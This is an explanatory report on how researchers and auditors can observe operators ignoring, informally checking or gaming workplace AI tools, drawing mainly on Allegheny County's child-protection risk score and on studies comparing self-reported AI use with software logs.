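# Methods for observing how operators work around AI tools

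## The behaviours to be observed and the traces they leave

A workplace AI tool is software that gives a person a score, alert, recommendation or draft to use in their job, such as a statistical formula that ranks loan applications or a language model that drafts letters. The operator is the person who does the work, such as a radiologist, caseworker, loan officer or air traffic controller. Designers and managers usually expect the operator to read the output, weigh it against everything else, decide, and record a reason if the decision goes against the tool. Instead, operators often ignore the output without telling anyone, test it in ways that no procedure mentions, or adjust what they type in until the answer suits them. Researchers, auditors and employers can find out about this through methods such as interviews, shadowing, software logs and planted test cases. Every method misses something,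 and what it misses depends mostly on the traces that each behaviour leaves.

### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

Ergonomists distinguish between work-as-imagined and work-as-done. Work-as-imagined is the set of assumptions, explicit or not, that people hold about how a job should be done. Work-as-done is how someone does the job, on one occasion or routinely. Hollnagel's *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (2017) traces the distinction to French ergonomics of the 1950s and offers two reasons why a gap between them keeps appearing.

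Work departs from written procedures for two reasons. First, anyone who writes a procedure has to imagine the conditions in which people will follow it. A chip factory can keep its conditions close to the plan, at considerable expense, but most workplaces can't, so people adjust as they go. Second, the planner is often distant from the work. If you plan your own day, you quickly notice when it departs from the plan and can revise either one, but you get no such correction when you plan somebody else's work in another place and at another time. Hollnagel thinks it practically impossible to predict in detail how that work will unfold. The designer of an AI tool is nearly always in this position.

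Hollnagel treats the gap as information about the work rather than as a list of violations, and Hollnagel and Clay-Williams likewise use the two terms without calling one side right and the other wrong. "Workaround" needs the same neutrality, and here it means a way of working that departs from the prescribed or intended use of a tool. In *Making AI Functional with Workarounds*, Lee, Narayan and colleagues (2025) borrow a compatible idea from the information-systems researcher Steven Alter, for whom a workaround is a goal-driven adaptation that gets someone past an obstacle in a system.

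### How a child-protection risk score works

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. This AI tool comes up repeatedly in research on this subject, partly because the county has been unusually willing to give researchers access.

A report begins with a call to a hotline, often from a teacher or a relative. A call screener takes down the allegation, identifies the children and adults involved and checks their names against the county's data warehouse, which holds administrative records from several public services. The screener then runs the tool, which turns those records into a whole-number score from 1 to 20. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the underlying model estimates the probability that a judge will order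 a child's removal from home within two years of the report. Its developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014, with 800 possible predictors from administrative data.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that each step on the scale is a ventile, or one twentieth of the ranked distribution, so a score of 20 marks roughly the riskiest 5 percent. In the version studied, the screener saw the highest score of any child on the report, so one child could determine the whole family's score.

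The screener recommends either screening the report in, which starts an investigation, or screening it out. A supervisor makes the final decision. For some reports the software also sets a default:

- If the score is 18 or more and at least one child in the household is under 16, the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" in place of a number, and the default is to investigate.
- If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, the label is "low-risk protocol", and the default is to screen out.
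- In all other cases the screener sees the number and no default applies.

Supervisors can override either default, and the department reports that they regularly do. They have to write out their reasons when they override a high-risk default (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*). The investigator who later visits the family never sees the score.

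The score does not affect whether the gravest allegations are investigated, because Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever abuse is alleged, including physical and sexual abuse. Staff have discretion only over the remaining reports, which concern matters such as neglect, truancy or a parent's substance use. These made up about 82 percent of all reports in the period after the tool's introduction, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023).

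The county's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, gives the official work-as-imagined. It describes the tool as "designed to support, not replace, professional judgment", and staff are to use the score alongside their experience and expertise. This guidance leaves open how much weight a score of 13 should have relative to a worrying phone call, and it is hard to see how a procedure could settle that.

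Other counties use similar scores with different routines. In Douglas County, Colorado, small teams of caseworkers discuss each report and reach an initial view before they open the score (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*). The score uses 460 predictors from past records and no information from the report under discussion.

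### Silent non-use

Silent non-use means leaving the tool's output out of a decision without recording or reporting it. The operator may never open the output, or may open it and set it aside. In one of the Douglas County meetings, a caseworker looked at a score of 12 and said, "That's a very neutral number for me." Teams there and the Allegheny screeners both tended to discount mid-range scores.

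Silent non-use is easy to confuse with an override, which is a recorded decision against the output. A supervisor who screens out a high-risk report leaves an entry and a written reason. A screener who ignores a score of 12 leaves neither, because that score sets no default to go against. Many systems keep an interaction log, a time-stamped record of what the software displayed and what the operator opened, entered or changed. For that score, the log will show that the software computed and displayed it and that the decision was saved, whether the screener thought hard about the number or forgot it at once. Non-use shows up only if the software logs opening the score as a separate event and the operator skips that step.

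An observer can learn a lot from a team that discusses its cases aloud, but with an operator working alone, the observer sees only a glance at the screen, which looks the same whether the operator uses the score or ignores it. The operator can probably describe a general habit, such as ignoring middling scores. It is harder for them to say whether they ignored the score in a particular case, because ignoring a number leaves little to remember, and they can't be certain that a number they saw had no effect on them.

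### Informal checks

An informal check is a test of the tool's output that no procedure requires and no system records. Asking a colleague is the simplest kind. Allegheny's protocol assigns one screener and one supervisor to each report, but staff share an open office. A supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that staff briefly discussed scores that made no sense to them, such as a 19 on a report whose allegations did not seem to warrant that score.

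The software keeps no record of a conversation in which an operator checks the tool's output with someone else. An observer can hear all of it, but only if they are in the room at the time and know the work well enough to recognise the conversation as a check. Operators should be able to recall it fairly well, because it was deliberate and involved another person. However, they may not think of it as checking the tool, in which case a question about "verification" won't bring it to mind.

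Some checks happen inside the software. Allegheny staff described computing a score without one family member, then with that person included, and comparing the two. The definition doesn't quite fit these checks. A system that saves every run will have a record of both, but not of why anyone ran the tool twice.

### Input gaming

Input gaming means changing what goes into the tool to get a wanted output, rather than to correct an error. In Allegheny, the type of allegation is one of the few entries that screeners can shape by their own interpretation, and it has counted towards the score since 2018. One participant told Kawakami and colleagues that they did not want "to go super crazy on allegations" where these would raise the score unfairly.

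Withholding information like this is probably the hardest form to detect, because a category that the screener chose not to enter looks the same as one that didn't apply. Repeated changes are easier to detect if the log keeps each version of an entry. It will then show that the operator entered a value, ran the tool, altered the value and ran it again, whereas a system that keeps only the last saved version will not. A bystander sees somebody typing and would need to have heard the phone call to know that anything was wrong. The operator knows what happened but has a strong reason not to mention it, because the entry is part of an official record.

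Whether a change to the inputs counts as gaming depends on its purpose, which keystrokes do not show. Suppose a screener takes a father off a report, runs the tool again and sees the score fall from 19 to 14. If the screener then puts him back, this was an informal check. If he was on the report by mistake and the screener leaves him off, it was a correction. If he belongs on the report and the screener leaves him off to avoid the high-risk default, it was gaming. The log entries for the correction and the gaming could be identical.

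People also reshape inputs with no particular answer in mind. Lee and colleagues describe a case at a university, where one of them wanted Microsoft's Copilot to answer questions about a staff development fund. The fund's transaction log, projected to exceed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, was too long for the model to take in, so the researcher wrote a script that condensed the data into short report files for Copilot to use. This workaround changed the input, but the aim was to get any usable answer at all. The researcher built it in private, and outsiders know about it because Lee and colleagues wrote it up.

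### Opening, agreeing and relying

People who ask whether staff "use" an AI tool may be asking about opening, agreement or reliance. Opening means the operator brought the output up on the screen. Agreement means the decision matches the output, whatever the reason. Reliance is how much the decision would have changed if the output had been different or absent.

For a single report, let D(s) be the operator's decision after seeing the score s, and let D(∅) be the decision the same operator would have made without a score. To measure agreement, you compare D(s) with whatever s recommends. To measure reliance, you compare D(s) with D(∅), or with D(s′) for some other score s′. The operator decides only once, so at least one of the decisions in the reliance comparison is always missing. In an interview, the operator can guess at a missing decision, but a log can't supply it for any single case,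 which is why some methods depend on periods when the score was wrong or unavailable.

A screener who has already decided to investigate and then opens a score of 19 has agreed with the score without relying on it. One Allegheny screener described working like this, looking at the score and often agreeing with it, but adding "I decide whatever I think". A screener does rely on the score if they are about to dismiss a report, see a high score and switch. Kawakami and colleagues watched this happen with a screener who had denied ever changing a recommendation because of the score. The two kinds of case look the same in a table of scores and final decisions. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gave a "concurrence rate" of 61 percent for reports that the tool had flagged for automatic screen-in. That rate measures only agreement, because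 some unknown share of the families investigated would have been investigated anyway.

Whether a score was available is even less direct evidence of what operators did. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a large county in the western United States whose case-management system could display the risk score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. Comparing the two gives the effect of having a score available, whether or not a given team looked at it.

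Reliance is also different from trust. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the risk the tool estimates is only one of the factors that bear on an investigation, so a screener can think a score is accurate and still decide on other grounds. Conversely, some Allegheny staff said they had followed scores against their own judgment because they believed the county's analysts were watching how often they disagreed.

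### Questions to put to any method

Four questions are worth asking of any method, and the first is which of the three behaviours it can register. An interaction log that doesn't capture conversations between colleagues will miss them however many years of data it covers. Similarly, in medicine, the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory cites an extensive review which concluded that different detection methods overlap very little in the safety problems they find.

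Direct observation also covers few cases. Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing, and saw screeners take 32 calls, of which 7 led to a recommendation made with the score. The county makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. If input gaming occurred in one report out of 200, a researcher who watched seven would have about a 3 percent chance of being present for it. Haim and Vaithianathan had roughly 130,000 observations, each covering one person on one report, but such administrative records don't include what the teams said to each other.

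Observing operators may also change how they work. Reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is being watched. The Douglas County caseworkers knew they were being observed, since they talked about it on the recordings. Logging software can have the same effect. An operator who suspects that a manager reads the log has a reason to open every score, but may not pay more attention to any of them.

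The last question is how much money and operator time a method takes, and whether it leaves operators willing to talk to the next researcher. Recording takes little time and money compared with transcribing and analysing the recordings. Douglas County videotaped 52 meetings for Eiermann and colleagues, and 41 of the recordings were usable. Research assistants transcribed and coded these by hand, and the researchers then did the qualitative analysis twice. This work covered 207 reports from one county.

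## How far operators' own accounts depart from the record

Most organisations start with self-report, which is what people say about their own behaviour in a survey, interview or diary, because it costs little and requires no access to anyone's software. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) point out in *Underreporting of AI use* that most measures of AI adoption come from self-report surveys, whose estimates can differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. Behaviour probably doesn't vary that much, so at least some of the surveys must be far off.

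If some people overestimate how much they use a tool and others underestimate it, the survey average may be about right, but the survey will be a poor guide to which individuals use the tool most. If nearly everyone errs in the same direction, the average will be wrong too. Much of the research comparing survey answers with logs measures how closely the two rankings of people match, which reveals little about whether people overestimate or underestimate their use.

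### Answers set against logs

In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) compared how often Microsoft product managers said they used generative AI with the number of queries they had sent to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in the company's office software. Product managers connect business goals and customers' needs with the engineers' work. The researchers emailed a survey to 5,111 of them and received 885 replies. Of those who replied, 731 also let the researchers see their telemetry, the interaction log that software collects automatically.

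The Spearman correlation between how much people said they used Copilot and how many queries they sent was 0.37. It measures how closely two rankings of the same people agree, from −1 if one reverses the other, through 0 if they are unrelated, to 1 if they are identical. People who reported more use tended to send more queries, but one ranking accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in the other (0.37 squared is about 0.14). A manager who used these survey answers to find the staff who rarely use Copilot would pick many of the wrong people.

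Part of this discrepancy comes from how use was measured. The question covered every generative AI tool, whereas the log covered only one, so a product manager who worked mainly in GitHub Copilot would appear to overstate their use. The answer scale was also coarse. Among respondents without staff to manage, 62 percent chose "daily or almost daily", which could mean two queries a day or fifty. The true agreement between what people believe and what they do is probably somewhat higher than 0.37, but by an unknown amount.

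*Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by McKinley and colleagues that found only a moderate correlation between how often members of the public said they used AI and their browsing data. The researchers collected more than 14 million website visits from 499 students and 455 members of the public, who each shared up to 90 days of browsing history. AI sites accounted for 1 percent of the students' visits and 0.44 percent of the public's. The data came only from Chrome and left out phone apps, so again some people who answered truthfully will have appeared to be wrong.

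This result applies only partly to operators. It concerns tools that people choose to use, so it makes sense to ask how often they use them. A call screener in Allegheny County runs the risk score as a routine step in handling a report. If asked how often they "use AI", the screener would give an answer that mostly reflected how they interpret the word "use".

### Uses too brief to remember

Much AI use consists of small interactions, which people forget. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared a short survey with chat histories that volunteers had exported from ChatGPT. The survey had 93 respondents. The main comparison was between the answers of 24 respondents who were willing to donate data and 24 donated histories, without linking any person's answers to that person's history. The survey asked about quantities that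 Voncken could also calculate from the histories, such as sessions per week and usual prompt length.

The two groups roughly agreed on the amount of use. Sessions per day and minutes per session overlapped, and the survey group reported only about 2.5 more sessions a week than the histories contained. They disagreed about how operators used the tools. Paragraph-length prompts were about 54 percentage points more common in the survey answers than in the histories, and one-line prompts were about 42 points less common. The histories also covered more kinds of task, with a median of four against two in the survey, and the extra kinds were mostly coding and translation.

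With 24 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of 20 points but is unlikely to produce one of 54. A difference between the groups is harder to rule out because the answers aren't linked to the histories. Still, forgetting would produce this pattern. Someone asked about their typical prompt will think of one that took some effort to write, not a translated phrase or a quick follow-up question. Voncken concludes that surveys give a workable signal of how much people use ChatGPT but easily miss the short exchanges.

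The volunteers were mostly young and male, and they described everyday use for study and work. The finding probably applies quite well to operators who open a chatbot on their own initiative, such as a caseworker who pastes in a sentence to have it tidied up. An employer who wants to know whether staff put confidential details into a chatbot needs to know about these uses, and a survey is likely to miss many of them.

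An experiment from May 2026 suggests that people also overlook small uses of AI when they think about how they generally work. For *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 simple tasks that a person could finish alone in under five minutes. One group of participants read tasks and said whether they would prefer to do them independently or with an AI model. A separate group completed four tasks each, with the option of using a chatbot. The first group chose AI for 33 percent of tasks, and the second used it for 47 percent.

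The gap was wider on the easier tasks, where 20 percent said they would want AI and 38 percent used it. For five of the tasks, including the sum 27 + 56, an average of only 2.3 percent said they would want AI, yet between 21 and 54 percent of those who did the tasks used it.

This experiment is weaker evidence about self-report than it may appear, because it asked about a preference and nobody had to remember anything. The researchers used separate groups so that stating a preference would not influence what people then did. They could therefore compare only averages and can't show that any individual was mistaken. The people doing the tasks may also have used the chatbot more than they would have at home, because it was in front of them and the study was visibly about chatbots. For surveys, the result implies at most that people who think they would never use AI for a task may answer accordingly,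 even if they recently did.

Operators can also easily miss gradual changes in their own work. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed two years of logs from programming software made by JetBrains. They compared 400 devices whose owners had come to use the company's AI assistant every month with 400 devices that never used it, and separately surveyed 62 professional developers about how AI had changed their work. The number of deletions per month grew by about 102 each month on the AI users' devices, compared with 7.6 on the others. Half the survey respondents said that AI hadn't changed how often they edited their code.

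The researchers also used the logs to count how often developers returned to the programming window from another program, as a sign of context switching. The number of returns rose by about 6.4 each month among AI users and fell by 7.6 among non-users. In the survey, 53 percent reported no change in context switching, and the rest split almost evenly between an increase and a decrease.

Sergeyuk and colleagues take this as a sign that developers' workflows can change without the developers noticing. That may be true, but the respondents and the device owners were different people, and 43.5 percent of respondents did say they edited more. The survey questions were also about the effect of AI, whereas a count of deletions reflects everything else that changed in two years as well. A developer who now writes far more code will delete more of it, and could reasonably say that their editing habits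 haven't changed.

### Stigma and pressure to adopt

Operators may remember accurately but prefer not to say what they did. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias, the tendency to answer in ways that others would approve of. Ling, Kale and Imas favour this explanation for a large gap they found at the University of Chicago.

In an anonymous survey, 338 undergraduates answered direct questions about their own AI use and indirect questions about their peers' use. About 60 percent said they used AI themselves, but the figure for peers was about 90 percent. The two figures should estimate the same quantity because the respondents belong to the population they were describing, according to the University of Chicago's account of the study.

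Suppose the true percentage of users is p, self-reports understate it by u points, and reports about peers overstate it by o points. Then p − u = 60 and p + o = 90, so u + o = 30. The survey gives only this sum, so any p from 60 to 90 fits the data equally well. The true figure is 60 if students are honest about themselves and overestimate their peers, and 90 if they hide their own use and judge their peers accurately.

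Students may overestimate how much their peers use AI. The Hechinger Report, a news organisation that covers education, notes that students have long overestimated their peers' drinking and drug use. AI use is also easy to notice on campus, on laptop screens and in conversation, so a minority of heavy users could make it seem universal.

The wording of the question may add to the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, the 90 percent is the share of students who believed that "the average student" uses AI. If the survey used that wording, a student who correctly thinks that 60 percent of the campus uses AI should answer yes, because most students do. The two figures could therefore differ even if all students reported their own use honestly and judged their peers correctly. This problem affects the answers about frequency less. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie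 About Using AI* (2025), Imas said that the most common answer for students' own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for their peers was four to five days.

The researchers showed the figures to a second sample of 98 undergraduates and asked them to explain the gap. Most pointed to shame, and some wrote that admitting to AI use would be like admitting that you were lazy or couldn't do the work alone. At least one thought instead that a small group of heavy users had led everyone else to overestimate AI use. These answers are good evidence that the stigma exists, but poorer evidence of how much it lowers the 60 percent figure, because they are opinions about what other students do.

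Imas estimates the true figure at about 90 percent, citing the number of laptops with ChatGPT open in class. But this estimate rests on the same kind of impression that may be misleading the students.

Some evidence of under-reporting comes from a survey that didn't rely on guesses about peers. According to The Cheat Sheet's *Research*, a newsletter article about academic cheating, Nguyen and Goto surveyed nearly 1,400 students in Vietnam in 2023, using a questionnaire designed to minimise social desirability bias, and found nearly three times as much AI cheating as students admit to. Students therefore probably under-report, although the Chicago data can't show by how much.

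Students are a poor proxy for operators here because students can be punished for using AI, while an operator's employer may have bought the tool and want people to use it. Imas expects the bias to reverse in that case, so that employees who are supposed to use AI overstate how much they use it.

Ulloa and colleagues found conditions at Microsoft that could encourage over-reporting. Among product managers without staff, 47 percent said their direct manager encouraged them to use generative AI, and one in four managers mentioned pressure from leadership to drive adoption. One respondent complained of "more performative posturing than actual innovation" and said colleagues publicised the slightest AI experience because they feared for their jobs. This is one person's view, and it isn't possible to tell from the correlation of 0.37 whether the 62 percent who reported daily or near-daily use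 were exaggerating. A bias towards over-reporting at work is plausible, but these studies don't measure it.

The same operator can have reasons to overreport one behavior and underreport another. The Allegheny staff who thought analysts were watching their disagreements with the score had a reason to say they always consulted it, and also a reason not to mention leaving out an allegation to lower it. A survey of such an office could overstate how often staff consult the score and understate how often they game its inputs.

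Who asks also affects what operators report. Verì (2026), in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, reports on 98 interviews at a software company that had commissioned the study. One staff member conducted every interview by video call, typed notes, sometimes paraphrasing, and made no audio recording. Of the 65 people who answered the standard questionnaire, 59 either knew of no company policy on AI or were unclear about its details. People who don't know whether their employer permits what they are doing may well be careful about describing it to a colleague collecting answers for the company.

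The scale's lowest point was "Rarely", so someone who never used AI had no accurate answer to choose. One team's form also had a different label at the top of the scale, and 31 of its 33 members scored 4 or 5, compared with 36 of the 65 on the standard form. Verì does not treat the two forms as the same measure. Without logs, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the teams and how much from the forms.

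Promising anonymity doesn't solve the problem, since the Chicago survey was anonymous. Indirect techniques can hide an individual's answer even from the interviewer, but Imas points out that these help less when people don't want to admit something to themselves. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of this bias across many subjects, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn that the remedies can also confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive.

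### Poor access to what moved one's own judgement

Even an honest operator with an excellent memory could misjudge how much they rely on the score, because they can only guess what they would have decided without it. The Allegheny screener who denied ever changing a decision because of the score may have been honestly mistaken in this way.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 278 online participants who judged four Amazon products as possible purchases for a friend. For each product, participants read the description first, then an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of four actual reviews, in either order. They rated the product after every stage, so the change in rating after the summary measured the summary's influence. Afterwards they ranked the three sources by how helpful each had been in deciding.

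Participants ranked the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6 percent of cases, but the summary influenced their ratings more than the reviews did in about 27 to 28 percent. Their rankings were correct about two thirds of the time. When they were wrong, they usually overestimated the influence of the reviews. They overestimated the influence of the summary in only about 5 percent of cases.

The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it equates "helpful" with "influential". A shopper might reasonably find a review that confirmed their opinion more helpful than a summary that changed it. Shoppers making an imaginary purchase also differ from operators, who see the same tool hundreds of times and may learn how they react to it. On the other hand, operators who think of themselves as independent professionals could have more reason than shoppers to discount a machine's influence.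 It would be unwise to apply the percentages to any workplace, but people who say they give little weight to an AI's output may well be giving it more than they think.

People can partly tell how much a source has influenced them. In the same experiment, participants tended to rank a source higher when it had moved them more, though the correlations were modest (about 0.22 to 0.25). *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), on AI advice tailored to the person receiving it, also found some agreement between felt and measured influence. Participants who rated their own expertise as low said the advice had influenced them more, and their judgements did move more. However, those who considered themselves more expert reported greater moral trust in the AI but moved less. Asking about trust would therefore have wrongly suggested that they relied on the AI more.

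Software developers have misjudged AI's effect on their speed too. In a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer over tasks when they could use AI, although they estimated that it made them faster. In an update, METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took about 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 percent less, though both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because many developers now decline to take part, or hold back tasks, to avoid working without AI.

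### What people say about checking

Surveys often ask AI users whether they check the output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, asked this as an open question in a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75 percent said they checked at least sometimes, including 13 percent who said "always", and 24 percent said rarely or never. A quarter described comparing the output with other sources, usually through a search engine. Some said they would ask someone if a result seemed off, which in a workplace would be an informal check.

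The survey included a behavioural exercise in which respondents highlighted words they liked or disliked in draft explanations and warnings about AI. They liked reminders to double-check results and disliked general statements that AI makes mistakes. This shows how people react to the wording of a warning, but the survey did not record whether anyone had checked anything, and someone who likes the words "Verify the results" may never do it.

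The 75 percent figure is more likely to be too high than too low. Respondents can easily tell that checking is the responsible answer, and at work checking may also be compulsory. One respondent reported checking everything because the company's AI policy required it, and an operator under such a policy who answered "rarely" would be admitting to a breach. Forgetting quick checks on a search engine would lower the figure, but nobody has a strong motive to hide those checks.

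Even when people truthfully say they check a tool's output, their answer is weak evidence of how many errors they catch. About 11 percent of respondents said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit fails when all the errors look right. Most errors could be of this kind for an AI tool such as a risk score, which gives a number with nothing obviously false in it.

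### What self-report can still establish

Self-report is most useful for things that leave no other trace, especially people's reasons. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 critical care physicians to choose treatments for written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. For all but one randomly selected case, the physicians also saw AI advice. Some saw a single recommended treatment, others saw several options to consider, and others saw options to avoid.

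The physicians' choices show an influence that none of them could have reported accurately. Physicians shown a single recommendation chose the treatment the AI had named in 26.8 percent of decisions, compared with 8.0 percent among physicians deciding without AI. The shift was about as large when the advice was poor as when it was good. Still, physicians who saw a recommendation chose one of the treatments an expert panel rated best in 56.3 percent of decisions, compared with the 31.8 percent they would have reached by always following the advice. When the advice was poor, they often picked a similar but better treatment.

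The treatment choices alone don't explain why a bad recommendation did so little harm, but the written comments offer a possible reason. Seven physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient or reassess the case, and five of the seven were in the group that saw a single recommendation. One described feeling "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Only seven of the 158 physicians who left comments said this, and people can invent explanations after the fact. But the researchers now have a specific idea to test, which they could not have got from the treatment choices.

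Reasons for not using a tool are even harder to find in a log. They appear only as missing activity, so people with different reasons might all look like staff who needed training. When Ulloa and colleagues asked product managers what limited their use of generative AI, 47 percent of those without staff mentioned inaccurate or poor-quality output and 37 percent mentioned a lack of time to experiment. One former journalist would not let AI dilute their writing voice. Another respondent worked for an organisation whose leaders still expected someone to take and circulate meeting notes in the traditional way, although Copilot could produce them.

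Operators are also the authority on what they believe. Verì's interviews show that most of the people interviewed didn't know what the company's AI policy was, although the interviews can't establish whether a policy existed or whether anyone followed it. For a manager who assumes staff are following the policy, their not knowing it is the more useful finding. Similarly, the Chicago students' explanations show a lot about how AI use looks to other students, whatever the true number of users.

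A single detailed account can also establish that a workaround exists. Researchers know that Allegheny staff compared scores with and without a particular family member because staff told them. Without that account, nobody would have thought to search the system's records for such pairs of scores. The interviews can't show how many screeners did this or on how many reports.

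## Interviews, diaries and indirect questions

When asked how they use an AI tool, many operators describe the prescribed procedure. They aren't necessarily hiding anything, since a general question invites a general answer and the procedure is a ready one. Interviewers learn more about work-as-done by asking about a single occasion.

### Going over one past case

The critical decision method, a form of the older critical incident technique, is an interview in which someone goes over one past event several times. According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, Klein and two colleagues developed it in 1988 during a project on fireground commanders for the US Army Research Institute. In its guide *Critical Incident Technique*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality recommends interviewing whoever made the main decisions in the incident. In Allegheny County that would be the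 call screener or the supervisor, not a manager who knows the protocol.

Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, gives a template for a short version. With the Allegheny risk score, the interview could run like this:

1. The interviewer asks the screener to walk through their most recent report: when it came in, what they were trying to achieve and what they did, step by step.
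2. The interviewer turns the story into a timeline, which the screener corrects and adds to. The timeline needs to include the moment the score appeared and what the screener had decided by then.
3. They go through the timeline again, one entry at a time. The interviewer asks what information the screener needed, where they got it and what they did with it. Hoffman's questions about "guidance" suit an AI tool well: why the person looked at it, how they knew if they could trust it, and whether they needed to modify it.
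4. The full method usually ends with what-if questions, such as what the screener would have recommended if the score had been 6 instead of 16.

The answer to a what-if question is a guess, whereas in the earlier steps the interviewer mostly asks about things that happened. The timeline also exposes gaps. If the screener remembers ending the phone call at 10:05 and sending the report to the supervisor at 10:40, the interviewer can ask what happened in between, and may learn that the screener talked to a colleague about the score.

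*Understanding capability, opportunity, and motivation for at-home COVID-19 testing in underserved populations* used this kind of interview partly because questions about a specific event may draw fewer answers that are scripted or shaped by social expectations. That rationale seems plausible, but it is not a measured effect. By contrast, *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) invited 16 people to discuss any uses of AI they had encountered or were otherwise familiar with. This is a good way to collect opinions, but the answers can include things the speaker has only heard about.

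The choice of case matters a great deal. Klein's method was meant for non-routine events, and researchers still tend to ask for difficult ones. *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases* asked ten specialists to each describe a recent complex case. *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025) asked instructors about their most memorable attempts to shape how students use AI, in the expectation that vivid experiences would bring out more detail. But a screener asked for a difficult or memorable case would not pick the day they ignored a score of 12. Asking for the most recent case, as Hoffman does, is better for catching routine workarounds. Drawing a case at random from the previous day's records is better still, because the operator can't choose a flattering one, though they may remember little about it.

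The wording of questions also matters. In the study of programming instructors, interviewers never named an AI tool first, and asked about a particular tool only if the instructor had brought it up. If a screener recounts how they handled a report from start to finish without mentioning the score, this may indicate silent non-use. But the score may have seemed too obvious to mention, so the interviewer should still ask about it at the end.

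Hoffman also has interviewers ask experts whether there have been times when the equipment or the data pointed one way and their own judgement another. The question makes departures from the tool easier to admit because it presents disagreement as a normal part of being good at the job. The answers can be very specific. One weather forecaster said she predicted when fog would lift by counting the visible floors of downtown buildings. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., no pilot would take off until after lunch. Hoffman remarks that a formal procedure would hardly allow such a rule.

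These interviews take a long time. In *Decision-centered design of a clinical decision support system*, each clinician spent two hours recalling one patient. Interviewers also need to learn the field beforehand, or they will use up an expert's time on definitions. Hoffman suggests that they may want to put off reading the standard operating procedures if they plan to check their findings against them later.

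### Replays and demonstrations

Replaying a session to operators means they don't have to rely on memory alone to explain what they did. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants wrote with an AI assistant that favoured either a positive or a critical view of social media. An interviewer then replayed each session to its writer, showing the text as it grew, the cursor position and each suggestion as it appeared, with the accepted ones highlighted. The interviewer could pause or jump to any moment and ask what the writer had been thinking.

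An interaction log could serve the same purpose at work. In the earlier example, a screener takes a father off a report and sees the score fall from 19 to 14. The log doesn't show whether this was a correction or input gaming, but the screener can say which it was, and is less likely to have forgotten the change with the entries on the screen.

Operators have more reason to be defensive in a replay interview, because the interviewer has a recording of what they did. Without a binding promise that nothing they say will count against them, a replay interview about input gaming would feel like a disciplinary hearing. Operators may also use the replay to work out a sensible explanation that never occurred to them at the time. It therefore makes sense to get their unaided account before playing the recording, so that the researcher can see what changed. Many workplace systems couldn't supply the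 recording, because they keep only the final version of each entry.

Operators can demonstrate how they use an AI tool without being recorded. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in healthcare, finance and management at their workplaces for about an hour and a half each, and had them show how they used their AI system. People demonstrate typical use, and probably tidy it up for a visitor. The most revealing remark about compliance described behaviour that a demonstration couldn't have shown. A crew member at a chain where software assigned stations and shifts said that when somebody came in to check whether staff were following the system, they would follow it for a while, "but eventually, we just go back to what we want".

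### Mapping how a task varies

One case shows what happened once. The functional resonance analysis method, which Hollnagel developed, is a way to describe how a task normally goes and how it varies from day to day. The analyst divides the work into functions, meaning things that people or machines do, and interviews the people involved about six aspects of each. For the function "run the risk score" in Allegheny, the questions and answers might look like this:

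| Aspect | What the interviewer asks | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts it? | The screener has taken the call and looked up the family |
| Output | What comes out of it? | A score, or a high-risk or low-risk label |
| Precondition | What must be in place first? | The people on the report match the right county records |
| Resource | What does it need or use up? | Administrative data and the screener's time |
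| Control | What guides or limits it? | The county's guidance and the supervisor |
| Time | When does it have to happen? | Before the supervisor decides |

The interviewer then asks how each function varies: whether it ever happens early, late or not at all, and what is different on a busy day. For example, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes screeners in Allegheny as making a recommendation first and running the score afterwards, so the score can affect the recommendation only if the screener goes back and changes it. At least one screener did change a recommendation after seeing a score, so an interviewer would want to know when this happens and whether the supervisor can tell.

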